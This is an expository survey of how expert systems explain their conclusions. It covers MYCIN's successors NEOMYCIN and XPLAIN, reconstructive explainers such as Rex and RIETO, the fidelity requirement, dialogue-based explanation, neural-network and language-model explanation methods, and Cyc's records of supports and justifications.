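In NEOMYCIN, Clancey and Letsinger stored the diagnostic strategy separately from the medical facts. The disease classification marks certain causes as common or unusual, and the meta-rules refer only to those labels. Under one meta-rule, the program pursues unusual causes, if there are any, after considering the common ones. If the current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, NEOMYCIN looks up the unusual causes, finds gram-negative rods, Enterobacteriaceae and *Listeria*, and investigates each in turn. Leukopenia is relevant to gram-negative rods, but the program first asks the broader question of whether the patient is a compromised host, as a physician would. Because the principle is separate from the facts about meningitis, NEOMYCIN can state it in general terms. Hasling and colleagues found such abstract explanations useful in teaching, since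 students can apply the same principle to other cases.

NEOMYCIN still could not explain some of its strategy. Its meta-rules came in a fixed order, which made it compare diseases at the same level of the classification before moving to more specific ones, and no rule contained the reason for this. Clancey found similar gaps in other programs. MOLGEN, which planned genetics experiments, chose its next task by numerical priority. Its designer had set the priorities to put off firm decisions for as long as possible, but an explanation facility could only have reported that one task had a higher number than another.

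### XPLAIN and the digitalis advisor

William Swartout found the same problem at M.I.T. in a program that used ordinary procedures instead of MYCIN-style rules. The Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which Gorry and two colleagues had developed, recommended doses of digitalis, a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat. A helpful dose is not far below a poisonous one, and some patients are unusually sensitive to the drug, so the program checked for conditions that increase sensitivity and reduced the dose if it found any.

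In the spring of 1979, Swartout asked medical students and fellows to use the program and say their questions aloud, and he answered them himself. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The program could describe its methods but could not have given this answer. If a user asked why it needed the patient's calcium level, the response was that it was trying to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium.

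Its explanations also included steps that meant nothing to a physician. For a patient with myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, the program reported that it had added myxedema to one list, removed it from another, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added myxedema to a third list. Most of this was record-keeping. The explanation only indirectly indicated the medically important step, which was reducing the dose by a third.

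*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) compares a consulting program to a recipe. A cook can bake a good cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder, and a program can give good advice without any record of the reasons behind its steps. The programmer used those reasons to write the code but didn't need to include them in it. Swartout's solution was to have another program write the consulting program and record how it did so.

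His system, XPLAIN, starts with two separate bodies of knowledge. The domain model contains causal facts of the kind medical students learn in lectures. For example, too much digitalis increases the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. Low potassium and high calcium in the blood also increase automaticity. The model does not cover what a physician should do about any of this.

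The domain principles contain methods, including one for anticipating a drug's toxic effects. Under this method, the program looks for any finding that causes the same dangerous change as too much of the drug. If the patient has that finding, the program reduces the dose. Otherwise, it leaves the dose unchanged. The principle does not mention digitalis, potassium or calcium, so it could also be used for other drugs.

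XPLAIN's program writer combines the two as follows:

1. It starts from the goal of administering digitalis and breaks this into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity.
2. It finds the principle for anticipating a drug's toxicity and searches the domain model for findings that fit. High calcium and low potassium both fit, because each can lead to ventricular fibrillation by increasing automaticity, as digitalis can.
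3. It fills in the method once for each finding. The advisor will reduce the dose if calcium is high, and reduce it if potassium is low.
4. It works out what the advisor should do if the patient has both. It checks in the domain model that neither finding causes the other and that their effects add up, and then arranges for the advisor to make both reductions, one after the other.
5. It requires each reduction to multiply the dose by a number below one. If the advisor subtracted fixed amounts instead, two reductions could produce a negative dose.
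6. It continues to break down goals until it reaches basic operations such as arithmetic.

In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) describes a patient whose calcium level is 13, above the threshold of 11. The advisor therefore multiplies the dose of 0.25 by 0.8 and gets 0.20. The old program could also have reported a calculation like this. XPLAIN can also explain why the dose is reduced at all, because it keeps the tree of goals it used to write the advisor, along with the principle and facts behind each step.

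When a user asks why the advisor needs the potassium level, XPLAIN builds the answer from this record. The goal above the current step supplies the first sentence, that the system is anticipating digitalis toxicity. The facts that matched the principle supply the next two: low potassium increases automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, and digitalis also increases automaticity. The completed method supplies the last sentence, that the system will therefore reduce the dose if potassium is low. If the user then asks the same question about calcium, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer that mentions the similarity to potassium.

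When XPLAIN answers a physician, it can also omit record-keeping steps that matter only to programmers. The person who writes a principle marks these steps, and the marks carry over to all the code generated from it, so nobody has to label the finished program line by line.

Writing down the reasons also uncovered a mistake. The old advisor treated myxedema as a cause of sensitivity, like high calcium. The new program writer would combine dose reductions only if their causes were additive, and myxedema did not meet this condition. Swartout went back to the medical literature and learned that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body, but does not make patients more sensitive to it. Myxedema therefore belonged in the calculation of how quickly the patient excretes the drug.

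XPLAIN produced major portions of the digitalis advisor, but Swartout still had to add routines for judging whether the treatment was working and for calculating how the body removes the drug. XPLAIN could not explain the checks it made when combining reductions, although whether two effects add together is a medical question. It also had no way to detect or resolve misunderstandings about unclear terms. One person in the 1979 trial was unsure whether "stable" kidney function could include function that was stable but abnormal.

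Swartout and his colleagues developed the approach further in the Explainable Expert Systems project at the University of Southern California. As in XPLAIN, a program writer built the advisor from a domain model and general principles, and the record of its decisions supplied the reasons. The new project also defined the terms used in those principles. XPLAIN had been weak on this point. Its principle for anticipating toxicity implied what a "sensitivity" was without defining the word, and Swartout had warned that this would cause trouble if a principle relied on several such terms at once.

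### Choosing how much of the reason to give

A system that stores long causal chains has to decide how much of them to show. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a prototype that based this choice on the user's level of knowledge. It stored medical concepts in a network and linked them with rules, many of them causal. The builder gave each concept separate scores for complexity and importance.

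Users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. The program includes concepts whose complexity lies between that number and a limit two points higher, and a request for more detail raises the limit by another two. Regardless of complexity, it always includes the two ends of the chain and any concept whose importance is at least two points above the user's expertise. When it skips a concept, it joins the ones on either side so that the explanation stays continuous.

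Wallis and Shortliffe use the example of how overactive parathyroid glands cause kidney stones. The last three columns of the table show which concepts the program mentions.

| Concept | Complexity | Importance | Expertise 3 | Expertise 3, more detail | Expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid glands | 3 | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| Raised cyclic AMP (a signalling molecule) | 9 | 1 | no | no | no |
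| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | no | no | yes |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | no | yes | yes |
| High calcium in the blood | 3 | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| More calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | no | yes | yes |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | no | no | no |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | yes | yes | yes |

At expertise 3, the user learns only that the glands raise calcium in the blood and that this causes the stones. At expertise 6, high blood calcium would be too simple to mention, but its importance score keeps it in. Such scores are a better guide to detail than the measure Davis used in TEIRESIAS, which he based on MYCIN's certainty factors. Those factors measure how strong a rule is, not how hard it is to understand.

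The builder has to choose the scores by hand, and they do not change with the topic. Wallis and Shortliffe point out that biochemical details can be unimportant for understanding one group of diseases and essential for another. A single expertise rating also cannot describe someone who knows a lot about hormones but very little about kidneys. The prototype had no English interface, so users had to enter their questions in a fixed format.

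### Can better wording supply the reasons?

Clancey and Swartout both argue that the problem with trace-based explanations is in the knowledge and not in the English. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation generated from a trace can express only what the system represents.
2. The reasons behind many rules were never represented in the system.
3. Rewording the trace therefore cannot supply those reasons.

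The first premise is close to true by definition, although a trace can contain more than it shows on the surface. Clancey recovered MYCIN's plan from its rules by listing the goals in order, and a program could do the same. The program could not recover the plan's purpose or identify which parts of the order were accidental. Clancey similarly says that structure and strategy can be separated out of the existing rules, but that support has to be added. The argument is therefore strongest for support, since analyzing the tetracycline rule, for example, would reveal nothing about teeth.

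The second premise rests on examples, but they come from two programs written by different groups in different styles. XPLAIN also gives some evidence for the conclusion, because Swartout used a simple English generator and attributes the better explanations mainly to the record of how the program was written. A more fluent generator could have made the old advisor's answer about calcium pleasant to read, but any mention of automaticity would have had to come from outside the program.

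The builder can type in the missing reason. One sentence about dark teeth, attached to the tetracycline rule, would have answered Clancey's question in 1975 without any causal model. When Wallis and Shortliffe chose not to break a rule into smaller steps, they similarly attached a short text describing the mechanism.

One of their examples shows the limits of such text. A user asks why finding bilirubin, a pigment from broken-down red blood cells, in the amniotic fluid suggests that the fetus is losing red cells. Stored text explains how the pigment gets from the fetus's blood into the fluid. The program then uses other causal rules in the network to generate a caveat: the inference is not certain, because the mother's blood may have entered the fluid after an injury or an earlier amniocentesis. If an engineer added another cause, the program could include it in the answer, but the stored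 text would not change until somebody rewrote it.

Swartout objects to stored text mainly because the programmer has to anticipate every question. The computer also doesn't understand the text, so it cannot use it to draw an analogy or to give the same reason at a different level of detail. MYCIN could not have used a sentence about teeth to decide when a dangerous infection justified breaking the rule. Text is still a reasonable choice for a reason that belongs to one rule and seldom changes. It works less well for strategy, which depends on many rules, and for a case like digitalis and potassium, where the reason comes from combining several facts.

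Richer models take a lot of work to build. Rebuilding MYCIN's knowledge for NEOMYCIN took many hours of consultation with the people who had written the rules, because they had not recorded what each clause was for. Clancey warns that this approach requires experts to classify their own knowledge, and that they may need a lot of help to do it. MYCIN gave good advice without a richer model, and he suggests that it may have succeeded because its rules were simple.

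Clancey concluded that causal knowledge should be stored alongside the diagnostic rules, even though the two partly overlap. He considered making the rules themselves more detailed, so that the program would reason through every causal step and the trace would include the reasons automatically, but he rejected this for diagnosis. A physician usually cannot observe how a bacterium travelled through the body and has to infer its route from the diagnosis, so a program that tried to establish the route first would be inefficient. In a demonstration program, he described the conditions of MYCIN's 40 rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. For the alcoholism rule, the program's explanation was that alcoholics can breathe in organisms from the mouth and throat and that their resistance to infection is low.

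Swartout first planned to write XPLAIN's record of reasons by hand, because he thought making a program write the advisor would be too difficult. He found that most of the work was in representing the medical knowledge, and that once this was done, generating the advisor was not much harder. He also considered working backwards from a finished program to the reasons behind it, but this would have required the same medical knowledge and a way to choose between several possible reasons for the same code. Neither Swartout nor Wallis and Shortliffe report testing whether users understood the new explanations better, so their papers give a clearer picture of the work involved than of the benefits.

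Clancey later had doubts about support knowledge itself. By 1993 he no longer saw a justification as an objective record of why a rule is true, since people can give many reasons for or against the same rule as circumstances change. He preferred to record what was wrong with the previous version of a rule and how people had used it. He also recognized that explicit reasons can make a program less flexible. NEOMYCIN had a general instruction to ask broad questions before narrow ones. If its builders had replaced this with the exact conditions that justify it, such as being short of time or looking for a rare finding, the program would have needed more information before acting and would no longer have followed the instruction in some cases where it was useful.

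## Whether an explanation may differ from the reasoning

MYCIN advised against tetracycline for young children without using any fact about teeth, so an explanation that says the drug darkens teeth already goes beyond the program's reasoning. In 1992, Wick and Thompson went much further and proposed what they called reconstructive explanation. After the program had finished, a second process could build an explanation for the end user that followed a different line of reasoning from the program's own.

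Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguishes the line of reasoning, which is the path the program follows, from the line of explanation, which is the path the explanation presents. In the traditional approach, the explanation is an edited version of the program's record. A reconstructive system takes some elements of that record and searches for plausible connections between them, drawing if necessary on knowledge the program never used.

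### Rex and the dam

Wick and Thompson's program, Rex (short for Reconstructive Explainer), was separate from the expert system whose answers it explained. It needed two bodies of knowledge of its own. One was a simplified map of the subject, which listed possible hypotheses and what it takes to move from one to the next. The other contained scripts for explaining those moves. Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues (2021), in *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe how Rex used them:

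1. Rex receives the facts that the expert system used or inferred in the case. A set of constraints determines which of these facts the later steps can use.
2. It compares the facts with its map and keeps the moves they support.
3. It searches backwards from the expert system's conclusion until it reaches the starting point, where there is no hypothesis yet.
4. It arranges the moves it has found as a story that runs forwards from the data to the conclusion.
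5. It turns the story into English by filling in templates.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) quotes Wick and Thompson's example of a dam. The evidence includes broken drainage pipes and uplift pressure, the upward push of water beneath the dam. Rex connects the two through soil erosion under the dam, which breaks the pipes, so water can no longer drain properly and the pressure rises. An expert system might have considered a dozen other causes before it settled on erosion, but the finished story includes none of that search.

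The case for this approach is a short argument:

1. A program works through a problem in whatever order finds an answer efficiently.
2. An end user wants grounds for accepting or rejecting the answer.
3. The steps that find an answer efficiently are often not the clearest grounds for it.
4. An explanation for an end user may therefore follow a different path.

Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, accept all of this. Their tool, RIETO, explains plans for cutting metal parts on a lathe. It uses none of the planning program's record, because they think the record is suited to computation and end users mainly want to know whether the plan is good.

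MYCIN supports the first premise. It asked about crowded living conditions right after asking about neurosurgery only because of how its builders had numbered the rules, and a physician loses nothing if an explanation omits that order. But this justifies only rearranging or shortening the record. Rex and RIETO can also replace the program's grounds with different ones. Justifying that requires the further assumption that good grounds for the answer are enough for the user, whether or not the program used them.

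Wick defends this assumption by comparing programs to human experts. Experts remember only part of how they solved a problem, so when they explain it, they fill the gaps with related knowledge, such as what they read in textbooks. Wick suggests that this freedom may be one reason human explanations are so good. But unlike an expert, a rule-based program can keep a complete record of its reasoning, so it doesn't have to guess what it did. People also tend to trust an expert's reconstruction because the expert has been right before, and a new program has no such history.

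### The fidelity requirement

Fidelity is the degree to which an explanation reports the reasoning that produced the answer. In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) put it first among their requirements for the Explainable Expert Systems project. They credit the idea to Swartout, whose XPLAIN system wrote an advisory program and built explanations from the record of how it had done so. They argue that users can trust an explanation only if it accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning.

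To ensure this, Moore and Paris want the system to generate its text from the same knowledge it uses to solve problems. They rule out text that a programmer wrote in advance, since it can fall out of date.

Most of Moore and Paris's other requirements are about the user. Explanations should follow normal patterns of conversation and take account of what the user knows. The system should be able to answer follow-up questions and explain the same thing in more than one way. A printed rule trace, however faithful, meets almost none of these requirements. Moore and Paris therefore agree with Wick and Thompson that a trace is not enough, but they want the system to improve the explanation while keeping it faithful to the system's own knowledge.

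Kühn and Birk discuss whether reconstruction deceives the user. The objection is that a convincing explanation is of little use if the program did not apply the knowledge in it to this problem and might not apply it to the next one. They concede this for developers, who need the real record to check that the program works. But they reply that end users most need a truthful assessment of the answer, and that an independent tool can produce arguments against the answer as well as for it.

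RIETO does offer such criticism. When a user asks why the plan has a certain cutting speed, RIETO collects every rule about cutting speed that applies to the part. It then presents the rule that fits the case most closely among those that support the planned speed. If rules apply but none support that speed, RIETO reports that it cannot justify the value and lists the rules that support a different one. A user can also propose another speed and see the arguments for and against each.

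### A right answer from a faulty rule

The benefits example can show what each approach would catch. John is eligible because he is unemployed (Rule 2) and has paid contributions (Rule 1). Suppose somebody has also entered a faulty Rule 3, which makes anyone without a job eligible, and the engine tries Rule 3 first. It correctly concludes that John is eligible. Mary has no job and is available for work but has never paid contributions. The engine wrongly concludes that she is eligible too.

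The reconstruction might use a separate set of rules, as Rex did, or the program's own knowledge base, as RIETO did. The table shows what each kind of explanation would contain, assuming the separate rules are correct.

| Case | Rule trace | Reconstruction from separate rules | Reconstruction from the program's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| John (right answer) | Rule 3 | Rules 1 and 2 | Probably Rules 1 and 2, which fit his case more closely |
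| Mary (wrong answer) | Rule 3 | No justification found | Rule 3 |

Both reconstructions give John a sound explanation that he can check against the law. But neither shows the fault in Rule 3, and a benefits officer who read a hundred such explanations of correct answers would have no reason to suspect it. The trace does show the faulty rule, and although John may not notice anything wrong with it, the officer probably would.

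Mary's case is more favourable to reconstruction. A trace would give her a rule that seems to support the answer she was hoping for, while a tool with its own correct rules would warn her that it could find no justification. The warning depends on the tool's rules being independent of the program's, because a tool that used the same knowledge base would have the same mistake.

Reconstruction therefore tests whether an answer is defensible, while a trace tests whether the program can be relied on for the next case. A user with a single decision to make may need only the first test. Somebody who approves hundreds of the program's answers needs both, and should know which kind of explanation they are reading. Wick suggests that reconstruction could also help with faulty rules, since trying to justify a rule the program learned from experience might uncover exceptions to it. This would work only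 if the system tried to justify the rule itself and not just the answers it produced.

Moore and Paris's method does not entirely solve the problem either. The program's knowledge base contains Rules 1 and 2 as well as Rule 3, so text generated from it could still cite rules that never ran. To avoid this, the system also has to consult its record of the session, which Moore and Paris include among the sources an explanation facility needs.

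### Explanation as a dialogue

Whether or not an explanation follows the system's reasoning, the user may not understand it. Moore and Paris report that in real conversations, people who ask for advice often don't understand the answer and ask further questions. They conclude that an explanation facility has to plan what it says, keep a record of it and be able to try again.

They illustrate this with the Program Enhancement Advisor, which suggests improvements to LISP programs. In one example, it advises a user to replace the command SETQ with SETF. Both commands assign a value, but SETF works on more kinds of storage location. The system plans its text as follows:

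1. The goal is for the user to decide to make the replacement. The system divides this into recommending the change and persuading the user to make it.
2. To persuade the user, it appeals to a goal they share, which is to make the program easier to maintain.
3. It chooses to contrast the two commands. Its knowledge base contains many differences between them, but only how generally each can be used bears on maintenance.
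4. It plans to say that SETF can assign a value to any "generalized variable". Its model of the user shows that this person does not know the term, so it adds a definition.

The user reads that SETQ works only on simple variables, while SETF works on any generalized variable, a storage location that any access function can name. The system keeps the whole plan, the other strategies it could have chosen, and any assumptions it made about what the user knew.

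If the user now types "Huh?", a system like MYCIN can only print the same rule again. The advisor can look up the goal of each sentence and choose another strategy for a part that may have failed. For example, it could explain generalized variables by analogy if its records include a similar concept that the user already knows. It can also avoid repeating the definition the next time the term comes up.

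This record describes the conversation, not the reasoning behind the advice, so a system could store everything it had told a user and still justify its advice with reasons it had not used. But dialogue makes it easier for an explanation to be both brief and faithful, because the first answer can omit most of the reasoning if the user can ask for the rest.

Researchers disagreed about how much of an explanation to plan in advance. Some wanted the system to plan and revise the whole text before showing any of it. Others, including Cawsey in a 1989 doctoral thesis at Edinburgh, preferred to plan and produce the text a piece at a time. Planning the whole text first lets the system polish it, but this takes considerable effort and allows no feedback along the way. Producing the text in pieces lets the system adjust as soon as the user reacts. Moore and Paris thought only experiments could settle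 the question.

### A separate layer for communication

Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues (1998), in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, found problems with both Rex and Explainable Expert Systems. Rex repeats much of the expert system's work because it has to find its own chain of causes after the system has found an answer. Few developers had adopted Explainable Expert Systems, and Barzilay and colleagues suspected that the extra work of writing down abstract knowledge seemed pointless to developers who mainly wanted the system to reason correctly. They mention a popular textbook that stresses the importance of explanation twice in its introduction but does not discuss it in the remaining 600 pages.

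They solved this by dividing the work between specialists. A knowledge engineer builds the expert system in the usual way, with help from a subject expert, who also writes sample explanations. A "communication engineer" studies these samples and designs a second, simpler representation of the subject that contains only what people mention when they explain it. The knowledge engineer then adds rules that fill in this representation while the expert system reasons, so the explanation facility doesn't need to reason about the subject again. A separate component determines how to put the content into words.

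The Security Assistant, which recommends ways to protect computer systems, represents "prevents" differently in its reasoning and its explanations. In its internal rules, "prevents" relates five things: a defence, its location, the damage, the places where the defence prevents that damage, and any damage that would cancel the defence. In the representation used for explanations, it relates only a defence and a kind of damage.

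In one example, the system recommends a type of access control to stop an attacker from substituting false data for a file at a site called Ramstein. The printed explanation gives the full chain:

1. The security measures prevent illegal local logins.
2. An illegal login may allow illegal access to the system.
3. Illegal access may allow someone to modify the file directly.
4. Direct modification may lead to substitution.

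The on-screen version is much shorter. It states the recommendation and links to two further questions about which damage the measures prevent and which assets they protect. Both versions use the same underlying content.

The explanation in this design is a simplification, but the expert system fills it in during the run. If a rule wrongly concluded that a defence prevented some damage, the mistake would appear in the explanation. A fault in a detail that the simpler relation omits, such as a condition that cancels the defence, could go unnoticed. Barzilay and colleagues concede that the method is not obviously suited to explaining why the system is asking for something, which is the other kind of question MYCIN handles, because their representation does not follow the reasoning step by step.

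### Neural networks and language models

A neural network has no readable rules to print, so most explanations of its answers are reconstructions. A common method, LIME, makes many small changes to an input, records how the network's answer changes, and fits a simple model to the results. Researchers judge the simple model partly by its fidelity, but the word has a different meaning here. Confalonieri and colleagues describe fidelity as how accurately the simple model imitates the network's predictions, so a model can have high fidelity without reproducing the network's steps.

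Testing for this weaker kind of fidelity would still have caught the faulty benefits rule. Rules 1 and 2 give the same answer as the program for John but not for Mary, so comparing the explanation with the program over enough applicants would reveal the mismatch. Wick and Thompson's approach explains one case at a time and doesn't make this comparison.

Written explanations can be harder to check. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes a network that produces sentences of the form "The bird in the photo is a White Pelican because...". Its training favours sentences that are relevant to the picture and specific to the type of bird. A sentence can meet both conditions without naming the features that determined the classification. The review also mentions that an image classifier may recognise a horse by the rider on its back. An explanation that cited the horse's mane and hooves would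 then be wrong about how the classifier recognised the horse, even if the picture showed both features.

A method called Rationales connects the explanation to the answer more closely. It selects a few words from a text, such as a review, and requires that those words alone lead to the same prediction as the whole text. The selected words are therefore sufficient for the answer, though the network may also have used other words.

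Large language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike Rex's story, this text can influence the answer, because the model produces the answer partly from the steps it has already written. But the text may leave out other things that affect the answer, whereas MYCIN's inference engine recorded every rule it ran.

One way to check an explanation is to change the input. Confalonieri and colleagues give the example of a person who is refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have received it with £45,000. This kind of explanation is always true of the model because it comes directly from the model's outputs. The same approach can test written reasoning. If changing one detail in the question changes the answer, and the written steps never mention that detail, they have left out something that mattered. If altering a written step never changes the answer, the answer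 may not have depended on that step.

Wick and Thompson's first premise also applies here. Text that helps a model reach an answer may include repetition and abandoned attempts, and a reader may prefer a tidy summary. This summary is a reconstruction and can hide a mistake in the longer text, just as Rules 1 and 2 hid Rule 3.

A language model can also be used only to word the explanation, while a rule-based system supplies the proof. Barzilay and colleagues divided the work similarly, but their text component followed explicit plans, whereas a language model can add or drop content. Given the five-line proof about John, it might write that he qualifies because he has no job and has paid contributions. This omits his availability for work, and a reader who doesn't know the rules can't tell that anything is missing. One safeguard would be to translate the English back into formal statements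 and compare them with the original proof. TEIRESIAS used a similar check, in the other direction, on experts' new rules.

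## What Cyc records when it reaches a conclusion

Translating an explanation back into formal statements is a useful check only if the system kept a formal record to compare them with. Cyc's record consists of assertions (the facts and rules in its knowledge base) and the links between them. According to Cycorp's *Glossary*, the main parts of an assertion are a sentence in CycL, Cyc's own language; a truth value; and a microtheory, the context in which the sentence has that truth value.

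### CycL, microtheories and default truth

Cyc's first language could do little more than link two terms through a named relation, for example to say that Vladimir Putin was a friend of George Bush. It could not express that all mammals have legs, or that Joe believes Tom's birthday is tomorrow. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006) describes how limits like these led to CycL, an extended form of predicate calculus, the standard formal language of logic. CycL also allows statements about other statements, so the knowledge base can record who entered a rule and on what date.

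Cycorp's *Features of MELD* (1998), a manual that calls the language MELD, includes a rule about birds. Without the prefix that marks Cyc's own terms, it reads:

```
(exceptWhen (isa ?BIRD Penguin)
  (implies (isa ?BIRD Bird)
           (skillCapableOf ?BIRD Flying-FlappingWings performedBy)))
```

A name that starts with a question mark is a variable. The part of the rule from `implies` onwards means that any bird can fly by flapping its wings, and the first line makes penguins an exception.

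Microtheories let Cyc's knowledge base hold contradictory statements. A father can tell his child that Dracula is a vampire and, a moment later, that vampires don't exist, because he is talking first about fiction and then about the real world. Cyc's builders put such statements in separate microtheories, and only assertions within the same microtheory must be consistent. By 2023, Cyc had about 10,000 named microtheories.

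Microtheories keep assertions short because the builders can state shared assumptions once for a whole group of assertions. "Fluorine is a gas" belongs to a microtheory that assumes temperatures and pressures in the normal range for the Earth's surface. This saves work, but someone who sees only the sentence in an explanation does not see the assumptions behind it. If Cyc uses a rule outside its original microtheory, the assumptions become explicit conditions of the rule.

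Cyc can combine a fact in one microtheory with a rule in another to reach a conclusion only if some microtheory has access to both. Suppose a clerk recorded in a 2024 microtheory that John has no job, and someone asks about his benefit in a 2026 microtheory that has no access to the 2024 one. Cyc then has no grounds for an answer, even though the fact and both benefit rules are in its knowledge base.

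CycL has five truth values: monotonically true, default true, unknown, default false and monotonically false. "Monotonic" means that the assertion has no exceptions. A default assertion holds unless there is evidence to the contrary, and a monotonic truth value always overrides a default one. Simple statements of category, such as "dogs are mammals", are normally monotonic. Almost everything else, including nearly every rule, is true only by default. Unlike MYCIN's rules, a default assertion does not need a numerical strength.

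### Supports and justifications

Each assertion has at least one support. If a person or another program entered the assertion, the support is an asserted argument, which records who entered it and when. If Cyc inferred it, the support is a deduction, which Cycorp's *Deduction* defines as a list of the premises that entail the assertion, one of which is a rule. An assertion can have both kinds of support, for example if Cyc infers something an engineer had already entered.

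The table shows how Cyc could store the benefits example, with invented sources and dates.

| Assertion | Support |
|---|---|
| John has no job | Asserted by a clerk, 3 March |
| John is available for work | Asserted by a clerk, 3 March |
| John has paid contributions | Asserted by the payments program, 1 March |
| John is unemployed | Deduced from the first two assertions and Rule 2 |
| John is eligible | Deduced from "John is unemployed", "John has paid contributions" and Rule 1 |

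The deduction for John's eligibility covers only the last step. The fact that he has no job is part of the deduction for "John is unemployed". To recover the whole argument, a program traces each premise back through its support until it reaches assertions that somebody entered. Cycorp's *Technology Overview*, a marketing document, describes this end point as the assertion's source, time and context.

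If a user keeps asking why availability for work matters, however, the chain ends with the name of the engineer who entered Rule 2. The user then knows whom to ask but still has no reason for the rule. Clancey found that MYCIN's tetracycline rule also lacked a recorded reason.

Cycorp defines a justification as a list of supports that show why an inference returned an answer. The list may include assertions and "HL supports", which stand for work done by specialised code. Under this definition, a justification need not include failed attempts or the order in which Cyc found the supports.

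Cyc also uses these records to keep its knowledge base up to date. If the clerk deletes the assertion that John is available for work, "John is unemployed" loses its support and Cyc should remove it, along with the conclusion that he is eligible. However, according to Cycorp's *Truth Maintenance System*, Cyc rechecks some HL supports only when a user requests it, so a conclusion that depends on one of them can remain after its grounds have changed.

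### What the inference browser showed

Cycorp's knowledge engineers had a much fuller record for debugging. While Cyc works on a question, it can record the information it uses and the decisions it makes in a data structure. Engineers could examine this structure in a tool called the inference browser, but Cycorp's *Inference* says they first had to run the question in "browsable mode".

The browser showed which rules and facts Cyc had used, which microtheories were visible to Cyc and how long each step took. It also did this for failed questions. If Cyc could not establish that John was eligible, an engineer could use the list of visible microtheories to discover that the fact about his job was in the wrong microtheory.

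Such a record contains two kinds of step, transformations and removals. In a transformation, Cyc uses a rule to replace one question with another. Cycorp's *Transformation* gives the example of a rule that Homer Simpson likes anyone who willingly eats doughnuts. If the question is whether Homer likes Bob, Cyc uses the rule to replace it with whether Bob willingly eats doughnuts. In a removal, specialised code settles a question directly.

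Cycorp warns that it takes "a great deal of practice" to understand everything the browser shows. For end users, Cyc could translate its assertions and arguments into English with templates, as MYCIN did with its rules.

### Is the parent smiling?

Lenat and Marcus illustrate how Cyc's kind of reasoning works with a person who sees their daughter take her first step. The question is whether the person is smiling. In English, the situation and the common-sense rules are:

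- **A0.** Person *p* sees an event *e* in which *p*'s daughter *d* walks, and *d* has never walked before.
- **A1.** People love their children.
- **A2.** People are happy to learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
- **A3.** People smile at things that make them happy.
- **A4.** A person's first step is a significant accomplishment.
- **A5.** If you see an event, you know who is performing it and what the action is.
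- **A6.** A daughter is one of her parents' children.

In logic, A1 becomes (∀x)(∀y)((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y)), which means that any person *x* who is a parent of *y* loves *y*.

The method is proof by contradiction. The program assumes the opposite of what it wants to establish, in this case that *p* is not smiling during *e*, and combines statements until two of them contradict each other. To combine two statements, it first has to unify them, which means finding values for their variables that make parts of them match. Lenat and Marcus describe the first two steps and say that about half a dozen more lead to the contradiction. One way to complete the chain is:

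1. People love their daughters. (A1 and A6)
2. *p* loves *d*. (line 1 and A0)
3. *p* knows that *d* is walking. (A0 and A5)
4. *d* has accomplished something significant. (A0 and A4)
5. The event makes *p* happy. (lines 2, 3 and 4, and A2)
6. *p* is smiling during the event. (line 5 and A3)
7. Line 6 contradicts the assumption that *p* is not smiling.

The other premises are given as true, so the assumption must be false, and *p* is smiling.

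Line 5 has a small gap. Under A5, *p* knows *d* is walking, but nothing in the list states that *p* knows this is her first time. Most readers will not notice, because they assume parents remember such things. A program that applied the rules literally would need another rule.

Lenat and Marcus treat the whole chain as the answer to "Why?". The answer starts with the point that daughters are children, so people who love their children must love their daughters. It leaves out the assumption that *p* is not smiling, which isn't needed until line 7 of the chain above. The first six lines therefore already form a direct argument, and the program only has to put them into English.

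The same proof could start from the assumption and work backwards. The first new line would then be that the event did not make *p* happy. The next would be that *p* doesn't love *d*, that *p* doesn't know what *d* did, or that *d* accomplished nothing significant. The proof would be just as valid, but these lines would make a confusing answer. Proofs by contradiction often have this problem.

A user who asks "Why?" again about line 2 gets line 1 and the fact that *d* is *p*'s daughter. Another "Why?" leads to A1 and A6. Lenat and Marcus want any trustworthy system to answer each further "Why?" with more basic knowledge, until it reaches statements it was simply given.

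### Why Cyc weighs arguments

Like most of Cyc's reasoning, the example is a strong argument but not a proof. The parent might not be smiling, because some people do not love their children.

Default rules also conflict with one another, which is a serious problem for proof by contradiction. If the premises already contradict each other, the program can reach a contradiction whatever it assumes, so it could prove both that the parent is smiling and that the parent is not. Microtheories prevent many of these conflicts, but rules in the same context can still conflict.

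In Lenat and Marcus's example, Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, a city in Spain's Basque Country. Three arguments bear on which language he mainly speaks at home:

| Grounds | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home | Fred mainly speaks Spanish |
| Most residents of Vitoria mainly speak Basque at home | Fred mainly speaks Basque |
| Comparatively few people speak Basque | Fred does not speak Basque |

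Cyc collects all the arguments it can find for and against each answer, then uses further rules to decide which to prefer. One rule is that a more specific argument overrides a more general one. The argument about Vitoria is more specific than the other two, so Cyc concludes that Fred mainly speaks Basque.

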